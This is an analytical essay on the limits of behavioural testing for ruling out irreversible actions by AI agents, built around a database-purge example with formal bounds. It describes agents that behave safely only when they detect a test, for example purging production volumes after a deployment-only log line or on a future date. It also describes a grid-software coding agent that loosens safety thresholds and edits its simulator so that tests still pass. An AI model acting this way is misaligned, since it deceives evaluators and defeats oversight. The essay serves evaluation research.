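# Can behavioural tests rule out irreversible catastrophic actions by AI systems?

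## What a behavioural test would have to show about irreversible actions

Developers and government institutes test AI systems before release by putting them in chosen situations and recording what they do. They run benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), red-team exercises in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, and simulated jobs in which a system works with files, code or a payment account. These are all behavioural tests because the evaluator examines only the system's inputs and outputs, not its internal workings. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) defines such a test as a finite procedure whose outcome depends only on observable behaviour.

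An operator can fix most of the faults that these tests look for. Some actions cannot be undone, however, so the operator needs assurance before the system is deployed that it will not take them. The question is whether a clean test record can ever provide that assurance.

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its data. The agent carries out tasks over many steps by issuing commands, including a purge, which permanently erases a storage volume. Purging is part of the job because the company has to delete old customer records and free up space. Before deployment, the company tests the agent for a month on a replica of its database. If the agent purges the replica, an engineer restores it from the original and the test continues. In deployment, the same command erases the only copy.

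### The purge as a decision problem

Researchers model situations like this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts on observations that do not fully reveal the state of the world. A POMDP has sets of states, actions and observations, linked by two kinds of probability. The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a. The observation probability F(o | s) is the chance that the agent receives observation o when the world is in state s.

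In the example, the state covers the contents of every disk the company owns, including whether a second copy of volume 7 exists. The actions are commands to list files, archive, purge, ask a member of staff or wait. The observations are log lines, file lists and messages, and the existence of a second copy may not show up in any of them. The line "volume 7, 92 per cent full" can appear whether or not there is a second copy, and so can "volume 7, empty" after a purge. The two cases differ in the transition, because the purge leads to a state from which an engineer can restore the data if a second copy exists, but not otherwise.

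The agent acts on the history, which is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and not on the state itself. For example, it might observe that volume 7 is 92 per cent full, list the files, and observe that nobody has opened them for three years. A policy π(a | h) gives the probability of each action a after each history h. After this history, the policy might assign probability 0.9 to asking a member of staff, 0.099 to archiving the files and 0.001 to purging the volume. These probabilities depend only on the history, so if the history is the same, they are the same whether the volume is a replica or the only copy. To purge replicas but spare a volume that is the only copy, the agent needs observations that distinguish the two.

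Nothing of value is lost when the agent purges a replica, so the evaluator has to score the command rather than the loss. The agent commits to the action when it issues the irreversible command, before any effect appears.

### Irreversible and catastrophic

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, divides the states of an environment into recoverable and absorbing ones. No sequence of permitted actions leads from an absorbing state back to where the agent started. Under this division, an irreversible action is one that moves the environment from a recoverable state to an absorbing one.

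Requiring that the world can be returned to where the agent started is too strict for most purposes. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of mixing cream into coffee, which nobody can undo but which the drinker wanted. It therefore calls an environment recoverable if the best achievable long-run reward is the same from every state. The definition used here falls between these two standards: an action is irreversible if no later action, by the agent or anyone else, can return the world to an acceptable state. Purging customer records that the company had to delete anyway does not count as irreversible. Neither does purging the replica, even though the command is the same, because whether an action is irreversible depends on the state in which it is taken.

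Irreversibility is also hard to detect from a log. Some methods train a classifier to judge whether two successive states are in forward or reverse order, and treat high confidence as a sign that the step is irreversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* points out that two identical states look the same in either order, so the classifier cannot distinguish an agent at rest from one that is permanently trapped. For example, neither an idle database nor an erased one changes from one hour to the next.

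This section treats irreversibility and catastrophe as separate properties, because either can occur without the other. If the agent destroys the only photographs of an office party that the company had meant to keep, the loss is permanent but small. If it locks the whole company out of its systems for half a year, the company may go out of business even if staff recover every file. Some of the literature merges the two properties. For example, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses "catastrophic" to mean irreparable.

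A definition that turns on the size of the loss comes from Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. They measure an agent against two reference values. The baseline value, V∅, is what the designer can expect if nobody deploys the agent and things carry on as they were. The orthogonal value, V⊥, is what the designer can expect from a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences; formally, a random trajectory that is independent of those preferences and has the shortest possible description as a computer program. Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

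V ≤ η V⊥ + (1 − η) V∅.

At η = 0 the condition covers any outcome no better than leaving the agent switched off, while at η = 1 it requires the agent to have undone everything that made the starting situation better than an arbitrary one. A robot that knocks over a vase falls below the baseline, but only by a small fraction of the distance to the orthogonal value. In the paper's small grid world, the baseline is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic. A more intuitive example in the paper is the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city. The easiest worlds to describe are one with every block drawn at random and one with nothing but air, and neither contains a city. For the company, the counterparts are disks full of random bits and disks full of zeros.

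Measuring actions by the value they destroy covers cases that a list of forbidden acts misses. A rule such as "never purge a production volume" does not cover an agent that encrypts the database and discards the key, or overwrites each backup in turn with a corrupt copy. A measure based on value counts all of these in proportion to what the company loses. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid any one such move after spotting it, but they argue that there are far too many possible moves to list in advance.

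They back this with a theorem about a very capable agent that maximises a fixed objective, which scores outcomes and only approximates what the designer wants. The amount of information the designer must supply to keep the result above a safety threshold grows with both the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome and the number of safe outcomes needed as fallbacks, since most will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they put the first at perhaps terabytes and the second at millions or billions. The proof makes the strong assumption that the value of one outcome carries no information about the value of another. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within clusters of similar outcomes, but not at all between them. They also acknowledge that developers often deploy systems with frozen parameters, which do not explicitly optimise any such objective in use,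 and they leave that case open. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about what a present-day data agent will do, but the argument against relying on lists does not depend on it.

Under that paper's conditions, random behaviour is harmless and the danger comes from competence. An agent that isn't capable enough to complete a purge will therefore pass a purge test, but its pass is not evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

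The definition of catastrophic performance is unsuitable for a safety guarantee as it stands, because it uses an expected value, averaged over the designer's uncertainty, so likely gains can offset an unlikely disaster. Suppose an agent has a 95 per cent chance of improving on the baseline V∅ by a tenth of the gap between V∅ and V⊥, and a 5 per cent chance of dropping the company to V⊥. Its expected performance is V∅ plus 4.5 per cent of the gap, so the definition does not even class it as detrimental, although a company with one database would want to know about the 5 per cent risk. The two reference values are still useful for saying which outcomes are bad enough to matter, but the guarantee itself has to limit the probability of a stated event, such as "the agent erases the only copy of the customer database during its first year".

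### Three claims about a clean record

Suppose the month of testing ends without a purge that the company would have regretted. The company could then make any of three claims, which differ considerably in strength.

The weakest claim is that the evaluator saw no bad act, which is true of the logged runs if the log is complete. A stronger claim is that such acts are rare under the test conditions, so that if the company repeated the same test many times, the agent would purge a protected volume in fewer than, say, one run in a thousand. Supporting this claim takes statistics, because even a moderately dangerous agent would be expected to produce a handful of clean runs, and a lower tolerated rate requires more runs. The strongest claim, and the only one that amounts to a certificate when justified, is that the probability of the bad act in deployment lies below a stated bound.

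Running the same test more times does not close the gap between the second and the third. If p_test is the probability of a bad purge under test conditions and p_use is the probability in deployment, repetition can make the estimate of p_test as precise as we like, but it does not by itself improve the estimate of p_use. Connecting the two requires a premise that the test does not supply, called a bridge assumption. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), which proposes a framework for tests in contained environments, makes the same separation. It recommends reporting that a system has some property in a given sandbox, over the cases actually run, and that this supports a claim about deployment only as far as the stated assumptions justify it.

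Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, identifies three requirements for the inference. The sample must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise. The test inputs must represent the inputs that arise in deployment. Passing must reflect a property of the system that extends beyond the particular test items, rather than a learned ability to pass the test. Meeting the first requirement lets the company make the second claim, but a certificate requires all three.

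Kaur draws a comparison with medicine. Regulators once took the absence of adverse events in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After thalidomide and other failures, they began to require trials with a calculated power to detect harm. They also became more careful with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. A surrogate supports a conclusion only if it predicts the real outcome in the population that will take the drug. A purge command issued against a replica is also a surrogate endpoint.

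A certificate also has to specify the period it covers. With a bound of one in 100,000 per decision, an agent that makes 10,000 decisions a year could have a nearly 10 per cent chance of destroying the database within the year.

### Why the first failure matters

Operators can manage without a certificate that rules out ordinary faults, because they can correct the faults that appear after release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an evaluation gap between how systems perform in tests and how they perform in the world, and concludes that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a system will fail. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Bad as those answers were, people could collect and study them to improve the next version.

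An irreversible action takes that second stage away. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that nearly all of learning theory assumes, openly or not, that a learner can recover from any error, and so can try everything. But a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. In a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent can find out which is which only by choosing one.

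Engineers can reset a test environment after a catastrophe, but Plaut and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet situations in the world that the laboratory never contained. They propose letting the agent ask a human mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. An earlier paper by Plaut, Zhu and Russell shows that, in general, an algorithm must either query the mentor constantly or face near-certain catastrophe. The 2025 paper makes another bridge assumption, that what an agent learns in one state carries over to similar states, and proves that the agent can then do nearly as well as its mentor while asking less and less often.

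The risk of permanent failure also grows with the number of steps an agent takes. If an agent has a chance ε of entering an absorbing state at each step, its chance of still being in the recoverable set after t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With ε at one in a thousand, about 37 per cent of agents survive a thousand steps and fewer than one in 20,000 survive ten thousand. *REVERSAL-BENCH* concludes that an agent without resets must end in permanent failure if it cannot completely avoid irreversible hazards. That is true if the hazard at each step stays above some fixed positive level, but not if it shrinks quickly enough. With chances of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on at successive steps, half of all agents survive for ever. An agent might reduce its hazard quickly enough by growing more careful, but the operator would need grounds for believing that it does.

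A first failure is less final when it affects only some of those at risk. If a thousand companies run the same agent and one loses its database, the other 999 can switch their agents off. If a single action could affect all of them at once, none would be left to learn from it, so they would have to rely entirely on evidence gathered beforehand.

### Two kinds of indistinguishability

Discussions of testing often turn on whether two things "look the same", and the phrase covers two situations with opposite consequences for the evaluator.

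In one case, test and deployment look the same to the agent, so it cannot tell whether volume 7 is a replica or the only copy. More exactly, every sequence of actions leads to the same observations with the same probabilities in both. This helps the evaluator, because a policy that depends only on history must then treat both alike. Santos-Grueiro calls an agent evaluation-aware when its behaviour depends on a signal that carries information about the test. This does not require strategy or intent. For example, a policy that purges only volumes with "prod" in their names is evaluation-aware if the replica's name does not contain "prod".

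If a safe agent and an unsafe agent produce the same test records with the same probabilities, no rule for reading the records can separate them, however many times the company runs the test. This can happen even when the agents issue visibly different commands, if the evaluator keeps only a score for finished tasks and discards the commands.

The two questions are independent, and all four combinations can occur.

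| | The evaluator can tell a safe agent from an unsafe one | The evaluator cannot tell a safe agent from an unsafe one |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent cannot tell test from deployment** | The unsafe agent purges volume 7 in the test at the rate at which it would in use. Enough runs expose it. | The unsafe agent purges only after a history that the test never reaches, such as a ninetieth day of work when the test lasts thirty. Both agents leave clean records. |
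| **The agent can tell test from deployment** | The observations give the test away, but the unsafe agent purges in the test regardless. The evaluator can catch it, though the rate in the test need not be the rate in use. | The unsafe agent purges only when the signs of a test are absent. During the test it acts exactly as the safe agent does. |

The lower right cell has attracted the most attention. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) argues that any leak of information about the test makes this case possible. As long as a system's inputs carry such information, policies that behave the same during evaluation can behave differently in deployment, and behavioural evidence alone cannot rule out such policies. The natural response is to make the replica more convincing, which moves the company from the bottom row to the top.

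It does not move the company from the right-hand column to the left. A perfect replica that runs for thirty days gives no evidence about day ninety, and the unsafe agent in the upper right cell can pass a test without being able to recognise one. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) derives conditions under which an evaluator with access only to outputs cannot separate safe models from unsafe ones. It also makes the point that the problem is ordinary, since it arises whenever deployment puts users in circumstances that the evaluation barely sampled.

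## When test and deployment look the same to the system

If the data agent cannot tell the replica from the real database, it will purge the real one at exactly the same rate as it purges the replica. This condition concerns only what the agent observes.

Imagine typing a fixed list of commands into each environment, regardless of what comes back. Each environment replies with a sequence of log lines, and each possible sequence has some probability. Test and deployment have coinciding observation streams up to step H if those probabilities agree for every list of commands and every sequence of replies. In symbols, for all actions a₁, …, a_{t−1}, all observations o₁, …, o_t and all t ≤ H,

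P_test(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}) = P_use(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}).

The condition does not mention hidden states, so it can hold even though an engineer can restore the replica but not the production volume.

### Why the purge rate carries over

Take a history (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, o_t, a_t) and write h_i for the part of it that ends with observation o_i. The environment supplies o₁, the agent responds with a₁, the environment supplies o₂, and so on. The probability of the whole history is the product of the probabilities of these steps, which fall into two groups:

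P(history) = [P(o₁) · P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) · … · P(o_t | h_{t−1}, a_{t−1})] × [π(a₁ | h₁) · π(a₂ | h₂) · … · π(a_t | h_t)].

The first bracket describes the environment and equals P(o₁, …, o_t | a₁, …, a_{t−1}), so it has the same value in test and deployment if the streams coincide. The second describes the agent and has the same value in both because the policy has not changed. Each history up to step H therefore has the same probability in test and deployment. Summing these probabilities over all histories that end with the agent's first command to purge a protected volume gives p_test in test and p_use in deployment, so p_test = p_use.

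Suppose the log opens with "volume 7, 92 per cent full" with probability 0.3. The agent then lists the files with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.25 the list shows that nothing has been opened for three years. Having seen the list, the agent purges with probability 0.001. The environment's two probabilities multiply to 0.075 and the agent's to 0.0008, so this route to a purge has probability 0.00006, whether or not a second copy exists.

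Zhang, Amin and colleagues (2026) use the same factoring in *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs*, but to learn the hidden workings of an environment from its logs. When they compare two candidate models, the policy's bracket drops out because it is the same under both.

The premise "the policy has not changed" is hard to satisfy in a real system because the policy includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, the settings that control how randomly it picks words, and the software that turns its output into commands. If the company changes any of these after the test, the second bracket may change as well.

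*SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages affect the safety of language-model agents, builds pairs of worlds in which the same action has different consequences. The two worlds share the request, the available actions and the way actions change the state, but differ in one fact, such as whether somebody has given approval. The system picks one of three scripts (check the prerequisites and then execute, execute directly, or do nothing), and the experimenters replay it in both worlds. The system sees no feedback during the replay, so it cannot adapt, and any difference in outcome comes from the world. The purge of volume 7 has the same structure, except that a deployed agent does see feedback, so the condition has to cover whole streams of observations.

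### Streams that coincide for ever, and streams that need not

Two environments can satisfy the condition at every length and still have different hidden dynamics. Zhang and colleagues start from a POMDP in which each observation is as likely in hidden state i as in hidden state j. Under some technical conditions, they construct a second POMDP with different transition probabilities, and no relabelling of its states turns it into the first. For any sequence of actions, both POMDPs generate each observation sequence with the same probability.

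Two observations are enough to illustrate the construction. Write the transition probabilities as a matrix T, the probability of observation o in each state as a diagonal matrix D_o, and the starting probabilities as a vector b. The chance of seeing o₁ and then o₂ is 1ᵀ D_{o₂} T D_{o₁} b, where 1ᵀ adds up the entries. Now replace T with G⁻¹TG, where G shifts a little probability between i and j but leaves b and all totals unchanged. Since i and j look alike, G can swap places with any D_o without changing the product. We can therefore move G right to b and G⁻¹ left to 1ᵀ, where neither has any effect, so the probability is unchanged. In longer sequences, each remaining G cancels with a neighbouring G⁻¹. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even infinitely many logs would not be enough to tell which of the two models is true.

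The proof assumes that every transition has some positive probability, so neither model contains an absorbing state. But an irreversible case is easy to build directly. If no log line ever depends on whether volume 7 has a second copy, two databases that differ only in that will always produce the same logs, even after the purge.

When a loss matters, the test and deployment streams are unlikely to coincide forever, because sooner or later a customer asks for a record that no longer exists and the agent reads the complaint. For the proof, it is enough that the streams coincide up to the point of commitment, meaning along all histories in which the agent has not yet purged a protected volume. A history that ends with the first purge command contains no observations from after that command, so nothing that happens later enters the sum.

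Routine purges make this condition harder to meet. The agent correctly erases expired customer records every week. If an engineer restores the replica after each of these purges, the agent finds volumes full that it emptied the night before, which never happens in production. That difference appears before the agent purges a protected volume, which breaks the condition, so the evaluator has to leave the legitimate purges in place.

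Some harms also take several commands. An agent that overwrites five backups in turn commits to the loss when it overwrites the last good one, so the two streams must match through the first four overwrites, including any alarms those overwrites set off. The result covers only the first commitment. Once the agent has purged one protected volume, the streams may differ, and the test gives no information about whether it would purge a second.

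### Actions that tell the two apart

The condition as stated covers every list of commands, including lists that the tested agent would never issue. Where it holds, test results carry over for any policy, including that of next year's model, provided the company tests that model too. For a single fixed policy, the streams only have to match along the histories that the policy can reach before it commits.

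The difference matters because some actions gather information. Suppose the ordinary log lines are the same in both environments, but a command that reads the disk's hardware details returns a serial number in production and "virtual disk" on the replica. An agent receives the same inputs in both environments unless it runs this command. If it runs the command before every purge, it can tell which volumes are real and, depending on how it is built, either spare them or purge only them.

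*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) provides a formal vocabulary for this. A probe is a planned sequence of actions paired with a set of possible replies, such as "ask for the hardware details" and "the reply is 'virtual disk'". The paper calls this a test, but "probe" avoids confusion with the evaluator's tests. A probe's chance of success after a given history is the probability that the reply falls in the set if the agent carries out the actions. Two histories are behaviourally distinguishable if some probe has different chances of success after them, and γ-distinguishable if some probe's chances differ by at least γ. Two environments can be compared in the same way. Their streams coincide up to step H exactly when every probe that fits within H steps has the same chance of success in both.

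A probe may have to be long to work. Nayebi points out that environments with different hidden dynamics can look identical on every goal of bounded depth. Zhang and colleagues study environments with more hidden states than possible observations, where no single observation can distinguish every mixture of states. A sequence of observations can do so only if there are at least as many possible sequences as hidden states. With two kinds of log line and eight hidden states, that takes at least three observations, and the agent has to choose actions that reveal the differences.

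An agent also has to remember what it found. Nayebi proves that if an agent's memory does not distinguish two histories that require opposite, confident bets, the agent must lose at least one of those bets. Training that rewards such bets therefore favours a memory that keeps the histories apart, but only if the training tasks depend on the distinction. An agent whose tasks never depended on whether a disk was virtual may ignore the reply even after asking for it.

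The evaluator can handle a known informative command by counting it. Suppose the streams coincide as long as the agent has neither asked for the hardware details nor purged a protected volume. By the same proof, whatever the agent does first, it does at the same rate in both environments. In deployment, a purge either comes before any such query, which happens no more often than purges did in the test, or it comes after a query. If q is the rate at which the agent made the query in testing without having purged first, then

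p_use ≤ p_test + q.

An agent that asked for the hardware details in one of every 200 test runs could therefore have a purge rate up to 0.005 higher in deployment than in the test. If it never asks, the two rates are equal.

This only works for commands that the evaluator knows to be informative. Comparing the existing agent's logs from the two environments will not reveal other informative commands, because those logs contain replies only to commands that the agent chose to issue. Zhang and colleagues call this a problem of action coverage, in which the data may fit distinct environments equally well if a policy rarely takes some action. They suggest choosing actions at random or pooling data from several policies. The company could follow that advice by running a script of random harmless commands in both environments and comparing the replies. The script need not include the purge, since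 the replies that follow a purge do not matter.

Another of their results is that, for some environments, any method of learning the hidden probabilities to a useful accuracy needs a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. The transfer argument requires the observations to match, but it does not require anyone to learn those probabilities. Where two environments are hard to tell apart because their streams are nearly identical, the agent has the same difficulty as the evaluator. The remaining question is how similar the streams must be for the argument to hold.

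### When the streams nearly coincide

No replica is perfect. Its disks may respond a little faster, or its staff may answer messages at odd hours. The usual measure of the mismatch is the total variation distance d, the largest difference between the probabilities that test and deployment give to any one event, where an event is a set of histories under the tested policy. "The agent purges a protected volume" is such an event, so it follows at once that

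p_use ≤ p_test + d.

Suppose that, after any given history, the distributions of the next observation in the two environments are within a total variation distance of ε. Then d is at most nε for an episode of n steps. To show this, we can run the two environments side by side, give the agent the same random numbers in each, and draw each pair of observations jointly so that they differ with probability at most ε. As long as the observations have matched so far, both copies of the agent have the same history and choose the same action. The probability that the two runs differ at any point is therefore at most nε. If they never differ, either both contain the purge or neither does, so d cannot exceed that probability.

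With ε = 0.0001 and n = 500, that gives 0.05. An agent can come close to this figure. Suppose that each step in production has a 0.0001 chance of adding a line about a real customer's invoice to the log, and that this line never appears on the replica. Over 500 steps, the probability that the line appears is about 0.049. An agent that purges volume 7 whenever it reads such a line will do so in nearly 5 per cent of deployments and in none of its tests. Deployment awareness requires only an observation that arises in deployment and never in tests.

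An extra 0.05 is a nuisance when the company can tolerate a fault in one run out of ten, but it makes the bound useless for a harm that the company can tolerate only once in a million runs. This argument would bring d down to one in a million over 500 steps only if the mismatch at each step were no more than two in a billion.

Suppose a replica has d = 0.05 and a fair coin decides between test and deployment. Given the full history of the run, the best possible guesser would be right 52.5 per cent of the time. Experiments on whether systems can recognise tests measure a similar kind of accuracy. A score this close to chance does not rule out a 5 per cent purge rate, even though it would look like a success for the evaluator. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* does not claim that anyone can estimate how much a record of the interaction reveals about whether it came from test or deployment,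 or eliminate the leak in practice.

The additive bound is a worst case over all possible policies, and a particular agent may be unaffected by the mismatch. In Nayebi's example, two environments differ only in how likely a hidden fact is. If the fact holds with probability 0.6 in one and 0.9 in the other, the streams are 0.3 apart. Yet until something reveals the fact, every even-odds bet on the future has the same best answer in both. An agent that only makes such bets, and makes them well, will behave identically in both environments at that stage. To rely on this, the evaluator would need to know that the agent is of this kind, which is a bridge assumption.

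### Ratios and coverage

A different way of measuring the mismatch keeps its force for rare events. Suppose there is a number C such that every history up to the point of commitment is at most C times as likely in deployment as in the test. Adding up the histories that end in a purge gives

p_use ≤ C · p_test.

If C is 10 and the agent purges in one test run out of ten million, it will purge in at most one deployment out of a million. If it has no chance of purging in the test, it has none in deployment either.

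The policy's bracket is the same in both environments, so it cancels when one divides the two probabilities. C therefore depends on the environments and not on the agent, and an evaluator could in principle calculate it before seeing the agent. If each observation is at most 1.0001 times as likely in deployment as in the test, then over 500 steps C is about 1.05, and the deployment rate is at most about 1.05 times the test rate. With a factor of 1.01 per step, C is about 145, and with a factor of 2 it is more than 10^150. Keeping the ratio small at every step therefore matters a lot, but a small difference between the two probabilities does not guarantee a small ratio. The invoice line has probability 0.0001 in production and 0 on the replica, so no finite C exists.

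A finite C requires coverage, meaning that every history possible in deployment must have some chance of arising in the test. The test does not have to match how often each history occurs in ordinary use. Suppose the company draws half of its test episodes from a perfect imitation of normal work and the other half from crises, such as a full disk with nobody on call. Every history from normal work is then at least half as likely in the test as in deployment, so C is at most 2, even though half of the test is devoted to the situations that worry the company most.

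Testing takes many more queries when inputs that are rare in the test are common in deployment. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* considers a trigger that makes a model unsafe and appears in a test query with a small probability ε, but is much more common in deployment. If it appears in one test query in 100,000 and one deployment query in 100, it is 1,000 times more common in deployment, so C has to be at least 1,000. An evaluator who runs m test queries can expect to meet mε triggers, which is only 0.1 after 10,000 queries. The paper shows that while mε stays bounded, no evaluator who sees only the outputs can reliably estimate the risk in deployment.

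A company can seldom show that its test covers everything, but it can set aside the histories for which the ratio exceeds C. If these have total probability u in deployment, then p_use ≤ C · p_test + u, since in the worst case the agent purges on every one of them. This puts the company's ignorance into a single term, but that term, like d, is added to the bound. If one deployment in 10,000 takes the agent somewhere the test could not, no test result can bring the bound below one in 10,000. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, given sufficient coverage, behavioural tests can bound how well a system complies within the regime tested, but do not measure its responses to inputs outside that regime.

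### What breaks the condition

The most common way to lose coverage is to let the agent see the date. Testing comes before deployment, so if each log line carries the true date, no deployment history could have arisen in the test. The total variation distance is then 1 and C is infinite, even if the two environments match in every other detail. No number of clean runs in 2026 can rule out an agent that purges every volume on 1 January 2028.

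The company can set the replica's clock forward or strip the dates from everything the agent reads. If the agent receives only the filtered log, the test and deployment streams need to match only after filtering. Live data is harder to handle because an agent that reads current news, prices or customer messages will receive text in deployment that nobody could have written at the time of the test. Filtering it all out may leave the agent unable to do its job.

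The streams were known to coincide only up to step H, and longer episodes take the agent past it, which is why the thirty-day test gave no evidence about day ninety. Deployment may also let the agent do things it could not do in the test. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how control over AI could fail, notes that benchmarks may leave out the tools, users, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does elsewhere. A command missing from the test has no measured rate, and it may be informative or irreversible.

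*Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of behavioural assurance, lists features of agents that make behavioural evaluation insufficient, including long tasks in which effects compound, the wider reach that tools provide, and the difficulty of attributing outcomes when several agents interact. In the proof, interaction changes the environment's bracket. If the company tests one agent alone and then deploys a thousand copies that write to a shared message board, each copy's observations include what the others have written, so the evaluator would have to test the thousand together.

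Memory and learning weaken the argument from testing in different ways. An agent that keeps notes between sessions still has the same policy, but its notes are part of its history. After a year they may contain things that no test session began with, so the tests don't cover the agent's situation. An update to the weights replaces the policy itself, and the new policy may act differently given the same history. Even a perfect replica of deployment then doesn't help until the company has tested the new version.

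The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes what happens when such updates never stop. Developers now train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it, so people are meant to use the same model that evaluators tested. Under continual learning, the weights change as the model serves its users. The article gives the example of an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, which refuses to write malware when evaluators test it. Some users push back on its refusals, many of them for legitimate reasons. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies users, it gradually refuses less, without anyone having attacked it, and after six months the evaluation no longer describes the model in use.

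In principle, the proof still holds for a system that keeps learning. The learning rule is fixed, and the current weights are the result of applying it to everything the system has experienced. The starting weights and the rule therefore form one unchanging policy that acts on a very long history. Zhang and colleagues similarly treat an agent's finite memory as part of the hidden state. But the test would have to cover the system's whole working life, including all the interactions that shape it. The company would also have to deploy the snapshot from before the test, because the system would have learned from being tested. The Initiative raises this last difficulty about continuous evaluation, saying that the evaluations become training data and the model may learn to pass them.

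The article suggests a drift bound as one remedy. This would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the model that evaluators tested, and would trigger a new evaluation if it strayed too far. How that distance is measured matters for the same reason as before. If learning raises the probability of a purge after some common history from one in a million to one in a thousand, the policy has moved by less than 0.001 in absolute terms, but a purge has become a thousand times more likely. To be useful against irreversible actions, a drift bound would have to limit the factor by which their probability can grow.

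As of January 2026, the Initiative's article reported that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models, and its author expected it to take a long time yet by the field's standards. The article also notes that developers disclose little about how often they update the models they serve. So even if a model's weights are frozen between updates, a customer who tested a system last month may not know whether the same one is running today.

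## What is impossible when the true state is hidden

The argument that a purge rate carries over from test to deployment also implies a limit on what any agent can achieve. An agent that receives the same history in two worlds acts with the same probabilities in both, even if the right action in one is ruinous in the other. Better training cannot remove this limit, because the agent lacks the information to tell the two worlds apart.

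Suppose the data agent reads "volume 7, 92 per cent full" and must either purge the volume or leave it alone. In one world a second copy exists, and the company gains g from the space that purging frees. In the other world volume 7 is the only copy, and the company loses L if the agent purges it. Leaving the volume alone brings no gain or loss in either world. The log is the same whether or not a second copy exists, so the agent purges with the same probability p in both worlds.

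Regret is the shortfall from the best choice in the world the agent is actually in. If a second copy exists, the best choice is to purge. The agent fails to do so with probability 1 − p, so its expected regret is (1 − p)g. If volume 7 is the only copy, the best choice is to leave it alone, and the expected regret is pL. Raising p reduces the first quantity and increases the second, so the larger of the two is as small as possible when they are equal:

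(1 − p)g = pL, which gives p = g/(g + L) and a regret of gL/(g + L).

No policy has a lower worst-case regret than this. With g = 1 and L = 1000, the best p is 1/1001 (about 0.001), and the worst-case regret is about 0.999.

| Probability of purging | Regret if a second copy exists | Regret if volume 7 is the only copy | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.999999 | 0.001 | 0.999999 |
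| 1/1001 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 |

An agent that never purges has a worst-case regret of 1, and the best possible policy reduces this by only a thousandth. Even that policy may be unacceptable, because it destroys the only copy once in every thousand times it encounters one. A company that can tolerate this only once in a million times has to give up 99.9999 per cent of the gain from legitimate purges.

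Someone who doesn't care about worst-case regret still faces the same trade-off. If the agent purges with probability p, it fails to purge when it should with probability 1 − p and purges when it shouldn't with probability p. These two error probabilities add up to 1 for every policy, so reducing one increases the other by the same amount.

### Tests that no agent can pass

Suppose an evaluator builds both worlds and awards one mark for purging in the first and one for abstaining in the second. An agent that purges with probability p in each world scores p + (1 − p) on average, so every policy averages one mark out of two. If the evaluator passes only agents that get both right in separate runs, the chance of passing is p(1 − p). This is highest, at one quarter, for an agent that tosses a fair coin, and zero for a careful agent that always abstains.

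No policy can therefore pass a test that requires it to be useful in one world and to abstain in the other after identical histories, so failing such a test is not evidence that an agent is unsafe. The evaluator can drop one of the requirements or give the agent a way to find out which world it is in.

A faint clue about the true state can reduce the errors only slightly. If the total variation distance between the distributions of histories in the two worlds is d, the two error probabilities add up to at least 1 − d. For example, if backup jobs tend to slow the disk slightly and this makes the distance 0.05, the error probabilities still add up to at least 0.95.

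### Why the agent cannot simply learn

Even an agent that works for years cannot always learn safely which environment it is in. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example much like the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In one environment, action a earns 1 at each step, while taking action b even once leads to a trap, where the agent earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions have swapped roles. Every algorithm has linear regret in at least one of these environments, meaning that its shortfall grows in proportion to the time it runs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a similar example, credited to Hutter (2005), and concludes that an agent can achieve sublinear regret only if it can recover from its mistakes.

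Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, add a safe option to this choice. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either commits, by following a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining earns 0, and the agent doesn't learn what committing would have earned. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. They measure how unfamiliar a situation is by its distance from those where the policy is known to work, and assume that the reward changes only gradually with distance.

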